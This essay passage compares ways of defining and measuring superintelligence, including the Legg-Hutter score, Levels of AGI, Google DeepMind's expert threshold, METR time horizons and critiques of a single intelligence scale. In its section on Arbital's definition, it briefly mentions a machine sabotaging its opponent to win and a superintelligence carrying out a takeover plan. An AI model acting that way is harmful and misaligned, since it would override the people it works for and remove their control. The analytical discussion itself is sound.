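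The score puts agents on a single scale, from those that act at random up to AIXI. This is its most important feature for the idea of superintelligence, because "far above human" then means a score far above a person's. Deep Blue is near the bottom because it can only play chess. A program that just records which action earned a reward after each observation ranks above it. If the program also remembers its previous move, it can win a game that rewards it only for alternating between two buttons. If it can look two moves ahead, it can learn to climb a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn and climbing earns nothing until it slides down for a much larger reward.

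Nobody knows what a person would score, though. Legg and Hutter suspected that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from human senses.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A small example shows how much a score depends on the reference machine. Suppose only three environments exist (the alternating game, the slide and chess) and we want to compare a general learner with a chess program. We use two reference machines. The plain machine has no special features, while the chess machine has the rules of chess built in, so it can describe chess in a single bit. The numbers are invented, and real descriptions would be much longer.

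| Environment | Bits on plain machine | Bits on chess machine | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Slide | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On the plain machine the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.30, and the chess program scores about 0.09. On the chess machine the weights are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/2, and the same two agents rank in the opposite order, with the learner scoring about 0.13 and the chess program about 0.47.

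Changing the machine shifts every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Such a shift usually matters little, but here the complexity is an exponent, so the 5-bit shift for chess multiplies its weight by 32, and a 100-bit shift could multiply a weight by about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

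Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can move almost any agent from one end of the scale to the other. For example, a version of AIXI built for one machine can be scored on another that gives 99% of the total weight to a single environment. In that environment, AIXI's first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The same construction works with any weight below 100%.

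They also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which the agent scores as close as you like to the maximum.

Such machines are hard to exclude as too contrived. A natural test compares one with an ordinary machine by how long a program each needs to imitate the other. But one of the machines in the proofs needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one while keeping an agent's score within a thousandth of the top score. Imitation in the other direction requires a description of the favoured behaviour, which can be as short as "do nothing". Requiring short imitation programs also leaves open which machine to use as the standard. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt by Markus Müller to find a natural machine by letting machines simulate one another at random, with short simulations more likely, and seeing which ones came up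 most often in the long run. The process had no stable long-run distribution.

Starting with a bad machine is much less dangerous for a forecaster than for an agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the forecaster makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes. An agent, however, can't recover if its first move takes it to hell. And if it wrongly believes that every departure from its routine leads to hell, it may never try one and so never learn that the belief is false.

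Yudkowsky's fallback, a partial ordering that would rank one mind above another only when the comparison was clear, fails here too. Suppose we call an agent better only if it does at least as well in every computable environment and strictly better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than any other by this standard. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards one of them forever after the first difference and punishes the other. Any ranking must therefore come from the weights, which depend on the machine.

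### What a complex real task adds to the score

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, we could learn little from the score about the abilities people attribute to superintelligence. Suppose the shortest description of an environment takes 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. The reward there is at most 1 and is weighted by 2^−1000, so the environment can change an agent's score by at most 2^−1000, which is less than 10^−301. If two agents differed only in that one succeeded there and the other failed, their scores would be the same to 300 decimal places.

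Real tasks usually need longer descriptions than that. Programmers have written simple chess programs in a few hundred bytes, but even a 400-byte description is 3,200 bits long and has a weight of about 10^−963. An environment that simulated a human body well enough to test a treatment for ageing would presumably need a far longer description.

Complex environments matter collectively because there are so many of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated 200,000 usable environments by writing random programs in a very simple language, and found that programs of 20 symbols or more held a significant share of the weight. An agent that was better at complex environments in general would therefore score noticeably higher. But when they inspected programs of about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible. Hardly any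 of these complex environments are tasks that people care about.

A forecast would therefore have to be indirect. It would require showing that agents with high scores are good learners, and that good learners on random programs are also good at medicine or diplomacy. The formula doesn't show this. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for definitions, which include exactness and fruitfulness, meaning how useful a concept is for stating general laws. The Legg-Hutter score is exact once someone has chosen a machine, but it has yet to prove fruitful for predicting what a system can do.

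### Ways to make real tasks count

Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of current or future human interest, or give such tasks, medicine for example, as much extra weight as we liked. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. More seriously, somebody would have to decide which tasks interest people, so the measure would no longer be neutral between species.

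Another option is to choose a reference machine that resembles the real world. Legg and Veness imagined one so realistic that the probability of meeting any challenge in the test would match the probability of meeting it in life. Its designers would have to decide what knowledge of the world to build in, and that knowledge adds to the machine's own description. To cut the description of a task from 1,000 bits to 10, the new machine must itself take at least about 990 bits to describe on the old one. Legg and Veness thought that such machines would be far harder to develop than simple ones.

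Experience can change the weights without anyone choosing them. An agent can discard the environments that conflict with its observations, and the remaining ones then count for more. If the remaining environments originally had a total weight of 2^−998, one with a 1,000-bit description, which started with a weight of 2^−1000, now has a quarter of the total. Genewein and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they think the fair comparison for a trained model is an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

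This may be the best of the repairs, since people also rely on what they have learned. However, the score then describes a system together with its data, so scores for systems that learned from different data are no longer on the same scale. Experience also doesn't help an agent that won't explore because it expects exploring to lead to hell.

### The objection to weighting by simplicity

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome measuring performance in a wide range of environments but reject weighting those environments by simplicity. They consider "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret very differently, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Machine-learning researchers have good reasons to prefer simple models, such as less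 computation and better predictions on new data, but those reasons don't require the world to be simple.

The charge of vagueness is only half right. Kolmogorov complexity is exact for a given machine, but the choice of machine is open. The charge that the measure gives almost no weight to most environments is stronger. This is true of any such measure, because infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if most of them are tiny. That gives us no reason to think that the environments with tiny weights are those we are unlikely to meet.

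Dominitz and Manski point out that the formula is a case of Bayesian decision theory, which averages results using a probability distribution. Other rules don't need probabilities. Maximin ranks agents by their worst result. In the example with three environments, the learner's worst reward is 0.1 and the chess program's is 0.2, so the chess program wins. Minimax regret ranks agents by their largest shortfall from the best available choice, and the smallest shortfall wins. The learner falls 0.8 short at chess, while the chess program falls at most 0.7 short, in the alternating game. The chess program wins under this rule too, and the choice of reference machine doesn't affect the result.

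Neither rule can rank agents across all computable environments. One of those environments gives a reward of 0 for every action, so every agent's worst result is 0. For every agent there are also environments that give a reward of 1 only for an opening sequence the agent almost never plays, so every agent's regret can be arbitrarily close to 1. Both rules need a shorter list of possible environments. Dominitz and Manski think that intelligence lies largely in drawing up a realistic list, but admit that "realistic" is hard to define.

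### How Google DeepMind uses the score

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues (including Legg and Hutter) use the score to argue that intelligence is a continuum with a known upper limit. On this view, one need not say exactly where human-level AI ends and superintelligence begins, as long as the two are far apart. They call their use of the score "not literal", and their practical threshold for superintelligence compares a system with large groups of human experts.

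They also concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. They add that a system's abilities on particular tasks may be very uneven even if its score rises smoothly with computing power. Their forecasts start from trends in hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency, which together multiply effective computing power by roughly ten each year. The forecasts don't use Legg-Hutter scores. They use the measure to support the claim that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, which doesn't require anyone to calculate a score.

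### Attempts to estimate the score

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published a related test in 1998, nine years before the formula. Their C-test asks for the next letter in sequences that short programs generate. It accepts a sequence only if no program of similar length continues it differently. For example, it rejects a, b, b, c, c, because the next letter could be c (one a, two b's, three c's) or d (one a, then two of each letter). Finding the shortest programs was slow. According to Legg and Veness, establishing the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs. They also considered the test incomplete because the test-taker never acts on anything and so never has to explore.

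In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test meant to work for animals, machines and extraterrestrials. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop at any point and still have an estimate, though longer tests give better ones. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2011, using environments that had three, six or nine states with random connections between them. People did no better than Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people. If so, a test designed to favour no species may still put people at a disadvantage, and a score far above the human one might not mean much.

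Legg and Veness wanted to stay closer to the original formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) uses a programming language called BF, which has only eight symbols, plus an added instruction that produces random symbols. A computer generates programs by choosing symbols at random. Long programs are less likely to come up, so the sampling provides the weights without anyone having to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Each program acts as an environment. The test discards programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, including any that never stop. It runs every environment twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

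Most agents played in 10,000 sampled environments. When each game lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as expected, with the simplest learners at the bottom and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, at the top. In shorter games MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, so the ranking depended partly on how long the agents had to learn.

Changing the number of symbols on BF's memory tape or swapping the order of rewards and observations made little difference to the pattern. This is mildly encouraging, since BF was the first machine the researchers tried, not one they found by searching for sensible results. But all the variants were close relatives of BF, so the experiment gives little evidence about machines that differ more. Random sampling also can't reach the tasks that matter most, because a tester would expect to draw a particular 1,000-bit program only about once in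 10^301 attempts.

More recent tests mostly have language models find short descriptions, without interaction. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models write the shortest program they can to reproduce given data. The length of any program that succeeds is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

SuperARC (2025) also asks models for the pattern behind sequences of increasing complexity, most of them binary. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), the models mostly replied with the equivalent of "print the sequence". That answer is a poor explanation of a pattern, but it may be the shortest program for a short string of random-looking bits. Hernández-Orallo, who has designed a competing test, objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences and doesn't exclude those with several reasonable continuations.

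Hernández-Orallo's new test, C-test ONE, uses a language model as the reference machine and hints in ordinary English as the programs. For example, an examinee might have to give the next five letters in the sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, N. "Chemical elements" is a good hint, because these are the first letters of the elements' symbols. Each hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence gets a score, and the lowest score is the item's difficulty. The score is the number of bits needed to encode the hint, given the model's probabilities after reading the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes. The logarithm term, which accounts for running time, comes from Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which is computable because it penalizes programs that run for a long time.

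An item can be harder than anything the reference model could solve unaided, because that model only has to follow the hint. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, 51 of 151 generated items passed all the checks. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve models. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with an index that combines many other benchmarks. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved about half the items at roughly 160 bits and fewer than a third at 190. The hardest item had a difficulty of 380 bits, so the test has some room to measure stronger systems, though few items lie in the upper range.

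The choice of reference machine still matters. With Qwen3-14B as the machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches the halfway point at about 87 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at about 77. With Phi-4, another small model, the figures are about 78 and 98, so the ranking reverses, as it did for the learner and the chess program. Some of the difference may be chance, since Phi-4 certified only 38 items, and not all of them were the same as Qwen3-14B's.

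C-test ONE also lacks the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted. Hints that draw on knowledge common in English-language and Western culture take fewer bits, which Hernández-Orallo lists as a limitation. But the difficulties reflect what people already know, and the bits relate to effort, since each extra bit doubles the time that a systematic search through the possible hints could take. At 160 bits, such a search might need around 10^48 steps, far more than any model can perform. GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore find the patterns by a faster method, and the score doesn't show whether that method would work on anything other than sequences.

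## Superintelligence as outperforming people on a wide range of tasks

Most people who talk about superintelligence mean a machine that does better than people at nearly everything. Bostrom's 2014 book similarly defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition needs no reference machine or default distribution, and it counts only tasks that somebody cares about.

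To apply Bostrom's definition, an examiner would have to list the domains, compare the system with people in each, and decide how large a lead is "great". The definition clearly excludes a chess program, however well it plays, and clearly includes a machine that left doctors, lawyers, physicists and diplomats far behind. But "virtually all" allows exceptions, so a system could qualify even if people still did something better, and Bostrom doesn't say how many exceptions are allowed. Two careful examiners could therefore disagree about a machine far ahead in mathematics but slightly behind at managing staff.

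The definition supports some forecasts. A system that outperforms people at nearly everything can do nearly everything that people can do, so it could presumably run a company or design a bridge. Whether it could cure ageing is harder to forecast, because nobody has done that. A system that greatly exceeds people at medical research should make faster progress than they do, but whether it finds a cure also depends on how hard the problem is. Genewein and colleagues set a very demanding threshold for superintelligence, yet they warn that even a system that met it might not be able to cure ageing or rearrange matter with nanobots.

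### The mouse and the cleverest human

Chalmers said a superintelligence's lead over the cleverest human should be at least as large as that human's lead over a mouse. Checking this means measuring both gaps and comparing them. A ranking isn't enough, because it shows only that the machine is above the human and the human above the mouse.

The comparison needs an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Everything people measure is related to capability but not identical to it, so equal increases in a benchmark score may reflect very unequal increases in what a system can do.

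Some existing scales have equal units, but they don't make the mouse comparison a good measure of superintelligence. Neuron count is one such scale. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse about 70 million, a ratio of roughly 1,200, so a superintelligence that exceeded people by the same ratio would need the equivalent of about 10^14. But neuron count measures hardware rather than ability, and an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

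The Legg-Hutter score has a different problem, which is that it can't exceed 1. If a mouse scored 0.2 and the cleverest human 0.7 (nobody knows the real figures), a superintelligence would need 1.2 to exceed the human by as much as the human exceeds the mouse, so even AIXI would not qualify.

Elo ratings look more promising, since a rating gap corresponds to an expected share of the points. They can also connect players who never meet, through a chain of opponents. One could try to link mice to rats, rats to monkeys, and so on up to people. The chain would have to use the same contest throughout, because a 400-point gap in maze-running isn't equivalent to a 400-point gap in chess. Mice can't play chess, and in a simple maze a person already takes the shortest route, so a machine couldn't do much better. Until someone finds a contest that suits mice, people and machines, the mouse comparison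 can only mean that a machine is much cleverer than people.

### Beating every person

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and co-authors at Google DeepMind avoided gaps by using percentiles. Their "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks) has six levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. Level 0 is no AI. Level 4, "virtuoso", requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 5, "superhuman", requires outperforming 100% of humans. A general system at Level 5 is a superintelligence. Narrow systems are rated separately, so Deep Blue can be a virtuoso at chess without being general.

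One person who reliably does better than the system at a task is enough to show that it hasn't reached Level 5 on that task, but showing that it has is harder. Suppose a system beats 300 skilled adults chosen at random. If 1% of skilled adults could beat it, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, so the examiner can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. No random sample can show that the share is zero. A more practical test is to match the system against the world champion, as IBM did when it invited Kasparov to play Deep Blue, but negotiating and choosing research projects have no agreed champion.

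Percentiles also stop at 100, so a system that narrowly beats the best person at every task gets the same level as one that is vastly better. The scale therefore can't represent the "greatly" in Bostrom's definition.

Google researchers returned to the subject in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing work lacks empirical grounding and proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Tests based on this taxonomy could provide firmer evidence for the levels. They would be better at showing when AI reaches the human level than how far a system exceeds it.

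### Choices that nobody can improve on

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia covering mathematics and AI alignment, requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either significantly better than all humans or optimal. The definition includes "optimal" because a careful human can always draw games like tic-tac-toe, so no machine can do better within the rules. Arbital adds that a machine with a strong enough goal of winning might sabotage its opponent.

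According to Arbital, a superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but nobody else should be able to say that its estimate is probably 10% too low. If there were a good reason to expect that error, the system would already have corrected for it. Arbital compares this to the stock market, where people without private information can't expect to foresee a 20% rise in Microsoft's share price.

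The same goes for plans. Suppose a person thinks of a plan that would achieve more of the system's goal than the plan we expected the system to follow. Then the system probably won't follow the worse plan. It might use the person's plan, or a better one that nobody has thought of.

This gives critics a way to prove that a system does not qualify. A critic could announce a correction in advance, such as adding 10% to all the system's estimates of building costs, and check it against new projects. If the correction kept improving the estimates, the system would not be superintelligent. Critics could also test the system's plans by carrying out a human alternative and comparing the results. The alternative would have to produce better results, not just look better, since a beginner at chess may mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder.

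Passing is much less informative than failing. A thousand failed attempts at correction may only show that the critics were unskilled. In some domains even a trivial program passes, because nobody can improve on a forecast of 50% for each toss of a fair coin. Testing a system's plans also requires knowing its goals.

Arbital's definition allows a useful forecast. If a person can see how to achieve something with the system's resources, the system can achieve at least as much. This is worrying when applied to a takeover plan that a clever human strategist could design. However, the forecast gives only a lower limit on what the system can do, based on what people can work out.

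### Google DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with organizations. At a minimum, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology, textbooks and other knowledge available in 2010. It must do this on virtually all tasks of human interest, and perhaps ten or more times faster, which means finishing in about a year or less.

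The human side can recruit from all of humanity and organize itself in whatever way works best. If one genius would do better than a crowd, the system has to outperform the genius. The system may also consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

Genewein and colleagues fixed a date because people can do more as their tools and education improve, so a threshold defined by what people can do would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that the experts with 2010 technology couldn't do this within their ten years.

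They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, so the programs of that time would have failed this test even at chess.

Genewein and colleagues rejected the idea partly because it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the superintelligent range. They also thought it encouraged people to overlook that somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile, even if people could no longer add any thinking of their own.

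An advantage of the rejected definition is that somebody could run the experiment. Nobody could run a comparison with the experts of 2010, because they would have to forget everything they had learned since then. Even if they could, 20,000 of them working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would put in 400 million hours, which at $100 an hour would cost $40 billion for one problem.

Old unsolved problems offer a partial substitute. A system that solves a problem a research field worked on for decades without success has outperformed a real group of experts. Genewein and colleagues list several recent AI results, including a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. But real fields are often smaller than the hypothetical group, and they spread their effort over many problems and coordinate badly. Proving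 a few theorems is also far short of outperforming experts on virtually all tasks.

The speed requirement is hard to apply to tasks that involve unavoidable waiting. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, no system, however intelligent, could finish the same trial in six months. A system could qualify only if it found a way to do without the trial, or if medicine counted as one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

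### An index with human anchors

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace such descriptions with a formula. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by the energy they can use. Chojecki's levels run from AAI-0 (fixed office automation) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence, meaning a system that is better than humans at any task).

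The scale has ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination with others, embodiment, accuracy of the system's model of the world, and economic throughput. To score an axis, a tester takes the raw result *r* and two anchors, a lower one *L* and an upper one *U*, and calculates

axis score = (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. *L* might be the result of a well-tuned language model and *U* that of an expert team. If the model completes 40 tasks out of 100 and the team 90, a system that completes 65 scores 0.5.

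The index is a weighted geometric mean of the ten scores. The tester raises each score to the power of its weight, with weights that add up to 1, and multiplies the results. This penalizes systems with uneven scores. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine axes and 0.001 on the tenth has an index of about 0.50, whereas its ordinary average would be 0.90. A score of zero on any axis makes the whole index zero, so a system that cannot control a body but scores highly on everything else could get the same index as one that scores zero on every axis.

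The formula has a ceiling, which matters more for superintelligence. In the example, a system scores 1 whether it completes 90 tasks or all 100. If expert teams supply the upper anchors, a system that equals them on every axis gets the same maximum index as one that is a thousand times better. A cut-off for superintelligence on this index therefore works only if the anchors are well above human performance. Setting them there requires tests that no human team can do well on and a decision about how far above is enough.

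Chojecki also measures how fast a system improves itself, as capability gained per unit of resources that the system chooses to spend. Chojecki proves that, under certain conditions, an AAI-3 agent that improves fast enough eventually becomes AAI-5. Whether any real system will keep improving at the required rate is an empirical question, and the paper's experiments, which are synthetic, don't answer it.

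*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same scale but replaces the single number with a separate score for each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory. Each score is based on the system's worst result across several sets of tests, and the system must pass a threshold in every family to reach a level. This removes the need to choose weights, but someone must still choose the families and the thresholds.

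### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR's time horizon also uses people as the yardstick, but it links the measure to an AI agent's predicted chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

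An agent with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on new two-hour tasks of the same kind, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time people need, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

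*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used longer and harder tasks. They found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months.

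The doubling time is more certain than the 27-hour figure. In the suite METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the same progress at about a working week, which is well within that range.

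The forecast also applies only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, since AI abilities are uneven. Its human testers resemble new hires, who start with no knowledge of a project, so an experienced employee would finish many of the same tasks sooner.

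METR's newer tests include work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete on their own 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. The agents' success rate therefore falls to 50% at a task length of around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Success also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts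 in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The data show that METR's measure quickly becomes less predictive when the tasks change, though not that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

### From 27 hours to 400 million

A naive extrapolation of METR's measure to Google DeepMind's threshold would put superintelligence early in 2034. The 20,000 experts put in 400 million hours, which is about 15 million times the current horizon of 27 hours, or some 24 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over seven years.

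The uncertainty about today's horizon hardly affects this date. Starting from three hours, as OpenAI's figures might suggest, adds about three doublings, or eleven months. A return to the older doubling time of seven months would push the date back further, to about 2040. A more serious problem than either is that the calculation treats the total labour of a group as the length of a task.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. People could share out the problems, and so could copies of an AI. A long task, in METR's sense, is one that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The length of the experts' task therefore depends on how far they can divide it:

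| How the 400 million hours divide | Length of each piece | Doublings above 27 hours | Time at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 400 million hours | 23.8 | 7.1 years |
| One ten-year project per expert | 20,000 hours | 9.5 | 2.9 years |
| Ten million separate one-week jobs | 40 hours | 0.6 | 2 months |

Genewein and colleagues' threshold doesn't specify how the work divides, which would vary by problem. Testing ten million chemicals by a fixed procedure is close to the last row. Developing a new physical theory may be nearer the second, since each idea depends on earlier ones. The first row can't describe any group project, because 20,000 people can share the work only if it divides to some extent. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 200,000 years to do it.

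A horizon also differs from the threshold in that it measures success half the time at tasks people have completed, while the threshold requires a system to beat the experts reliably at virtually everything. An agent could in principle finish every task that a person can, and so have no measurable limit to its horizon, without doing any of them better than the best expert.

Extending the measurements would not help for long. To give a task a length, METR needs people who finish it, or at least an expert who can estimate how long they would take. It could perhaps pay people to work on a problem for a few months, but for a ten-year project it would have to rely on guesses or historical records, and the records favour projects that succeeded. If nobody has solved a problem, there is no completion time to record. A cure for ageing might take 20,000 experts ten years or a thousand years, or people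 might never find one, and METR would need to know which before it could place the task on its scale.

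## The view that no single quantity deserves the name

Some critics conclude from the difficulty of building a scale for intelligence that there is nothing to measure. They may be objecting to the word "intelligence", to the idea that all minds lie on a single scale, or to the feats that people expect of a superintelligence, and a successful objection to one of these may not count against the others. For example, a doctor who thinks "fitness" is a hopelessly vague word can still predict that a marathon runner will climb the stairs faster than a patient with heart failure.

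### A word without theorems

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, objects mainly to the word "intelligence". *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026), published on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that mathematics and computer science have no concept of intelligence that lets anyone prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test for it. In Adams's view, abbreviations such as ASI only make the word sound technical. Adams also suspects that no definition would last, because people stop calling a mental process intelligent once they know how to program it. Compilers, for example, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, once counted as AI.

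Computational hardness, by contrast, has an exact meaning. A salesperson can visit 60 cities and return home by about 7 × 10^79 different routes. If someone claims a route is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, you can check in minutes by adding up the distances. But nobody knows a method that finds such a route quickly for every map as the number of cities grows. The problem is NP-complete, which means its answers are easy to check and a fast method for solving it would also solve thousands of other problems quickly. Most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody had proved this when Adams wrote.

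The theory classifies problems and ignores who is solving them, so its limits apply to any computer, however clever its program. Adams suggests building barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do with codes, and expects AI to run into plenty of hard problems anyway. (How much this restrains a real system depends on typical cases as well as the worst ones.)

The claim about theorems is partly wrong, because the Legg-Hutter score is a formal definition of intelligence and Leike and Hutter proved several theorems about it. Those theorems barely weaken Adams's argument, though, since they mostly show how heavily the score depends on the reference machine. No theorem connects a score to what a system could do in the world.

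Proof that a problem is computationally hard can't help us predict whether a mouse, a person or a machine would win a contest, because the limit applies equally to all three. Computer scientists have proved that the number of steps needed for perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. The chess program Stockfish still beats every human, because it only has to find better moves than its opponent.

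MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) addressed the complaint about definitions long before Adams's essay, arguing that precise definitions usually come at the end of research. Mathematicians used the square root of −1 for about two hundred years before they worked out what it meant. Engineers made progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on what counted as one. A modified 1955 Studebaker could detect obstacles with sound waves and brake, but somebody had to program every turn in advance. In 1995 the Navlab car crossed the United States and drove itself 98.2% of the way. Engineers could see the improvement from accident rates and the share of each trip the car drove alone.

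Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about danger in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on their book's website. People made fire before they understood combustion, and a forest fire burns you whether or not you know any chemistry.

This is a good answer to the objection about the word, but it helps much less with forecasts. People who had never heard of oxygen knew from long experience that dry wood burns and that wind spreads a fire. More than a century before physicists explained what temperature was, Fahrenheit's thermometers showed when water was about to freeze. These rough concepts were useful because people had seen many times what happened in the cases they described, and nobody has such experience of a superintelligence.

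Adams demands a theory at least as strict as complexity theory before anyone takes extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of computing research. That standard is too high, because it would also forbid drastic action against a new virus, since no theorem limits how many people a virus can kill. But epidemiologists can point to earlier epidemics, while people who fear superintelligence have to argue from more distant comparisons, such as humans and chimpanzees.

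### Uneven abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept the term "intelligence" and define it much as Legg and Hutter did informally, adding that the system must achieve its goals by using information. But they reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence, and with it the familiar progression from narrow AI through human-level general AI to superintelligence. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and to make errors that hardly any person would make. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems with this mixture of abilities "savants".

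Their main argument is that any formula for combining abilities into one number is arbitrary, and that an equally plausible formula would give a very different result. Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 in each of science, persuasion and manual work, while an AI scores 95, 90 and 20. If the three count equally, the AI averages 68 and is ahead, but if manual work counts for half, it averages 56 and is behind. Nothing about the person or the AI determines which weights are right. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart likewise find that definitions of human-level AI rest on incompatible values.

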